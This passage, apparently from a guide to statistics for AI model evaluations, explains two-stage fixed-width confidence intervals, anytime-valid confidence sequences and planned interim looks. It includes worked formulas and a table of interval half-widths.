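Mukhopadhyay and Chattopadhyay (2011), in *On Two-Stage Fixed-Width Confidence Interval Procedures for the Mean*, simulated the two-stage procedure 100,000 times for a 90% interval that would take 43 observations if σ were known. The total number of observations averaged 54 with a pilot of 10, but the largest was 224. With a pilot of 20, the average was 48 and the largest 143. Coverage was just over 90% in both cases. An evaluator should therefore check that the budget covers the extra runs needed if the pilot overestimates σ, since stopping the second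 stage early loses the guaranteed width.

Stein's proof assumes normally distributed scores and a system that doesn't change between the two stages. For other distributions, *Guaranteed Conservative Fixed Width Confidence Intervals Via Monte Carlo Sampling* (2012) multiplies the pilot variance by a safety factor and uses a Berry–Esseen bound to choose the size of the second stage. The chance that the inflated variance is still too small depends on the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, so the evaluator has to assume something about rare scores. The method suits simulations that take little compute better than runs of an agent.

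### Intervals that allow looking at any time

Some evaluators want to look at the results as they come in and decide then whether to stop. An ordinary t interval isn't reliable for this without a limit on the number of runs, because if someone keeps adding runs and recalculating the interval, it will eventually exclude the true mean with probability 1.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each n, built so that, with probability at least 95%, all of them contain μ. The evaluator can therefore stop at any point, for any reason, and report the current interval.

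*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how models work internally, gives a simple construction for scores between 0 and 1. It divides the permitted error of 5% among all possible values of n, giving n the share

δ_n = 6 × 0.05/(π²n²)

These shares add up to 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a half-width of √(ln(2/δ_n)/(2n)) at each n. For five run scores this is 86 points, and reducing it to one point takes about 139,000 runs. The method is practical only with thousands of observations that each take little compute, such as answers to single questions.

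If the scores are normal, much narrower sequences are possible. *Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance* (Wang and Ramdas, 2023) develops several, building on work by Tze Leung Lai from 1976. The idea can be explained with a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets, at fair odds, against the claim that the long-run mean is some value μ₀. If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to gain, and by Ville's inequality the capital has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The 95% confidence sequence contains every μ₀ for which the capital is still below 20.

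For one of these sequences, the capital after n runs is

M = √(k/(n + k)) × (1 − nT²/((n + k)(n − 1 + T²)))^(−n/2)

where T is the ordinary t-statistic for μ₀ and k is a positive number that the evaluator picks before the first run. A smaller k suits a gambler who expects μ to be many standard deviations from μ₀. With k = 0.2, solving M = 20 gives these half-widths:

| Runs n | Ordinary t interval | Confidence sequence |
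|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.24s | 2.38s |
| 10 | 0.72s | 1.27s |
| 30 | 0.37s | 0.66s |

Being able to check the interval after every run makes it a little less than twice as wide. For σ = 1.5, reaching ±1 point typically takes about 30 runs, compared with 12 under a fixed plan and 18 with Stein's procedure. After three runs, this sequence does not yet exclude any possible score.

An evaluator who needs only a few looks can get narrower intervals by dividing the 5% error probability equally among them. With looks planned at 5, 10 and 15 runs, each look uses a 98.3% t interval, with critical values of 3.96, 2.93 and 2.72 respectively. The evaluator may stop at any of the three, and the half-width at 15 runs is 0.70s, compared with 0.97s for the confidence sequence.

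Confidence sequences may be more useful for reducing the number of questions than the number of runs. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses earlier models' answers to the same benchmark to predict how a new model will do, then uses the predictions to help choose which questions to ask next. The evaluator can stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. The interval keeps its coverage even if the predictions are poor.
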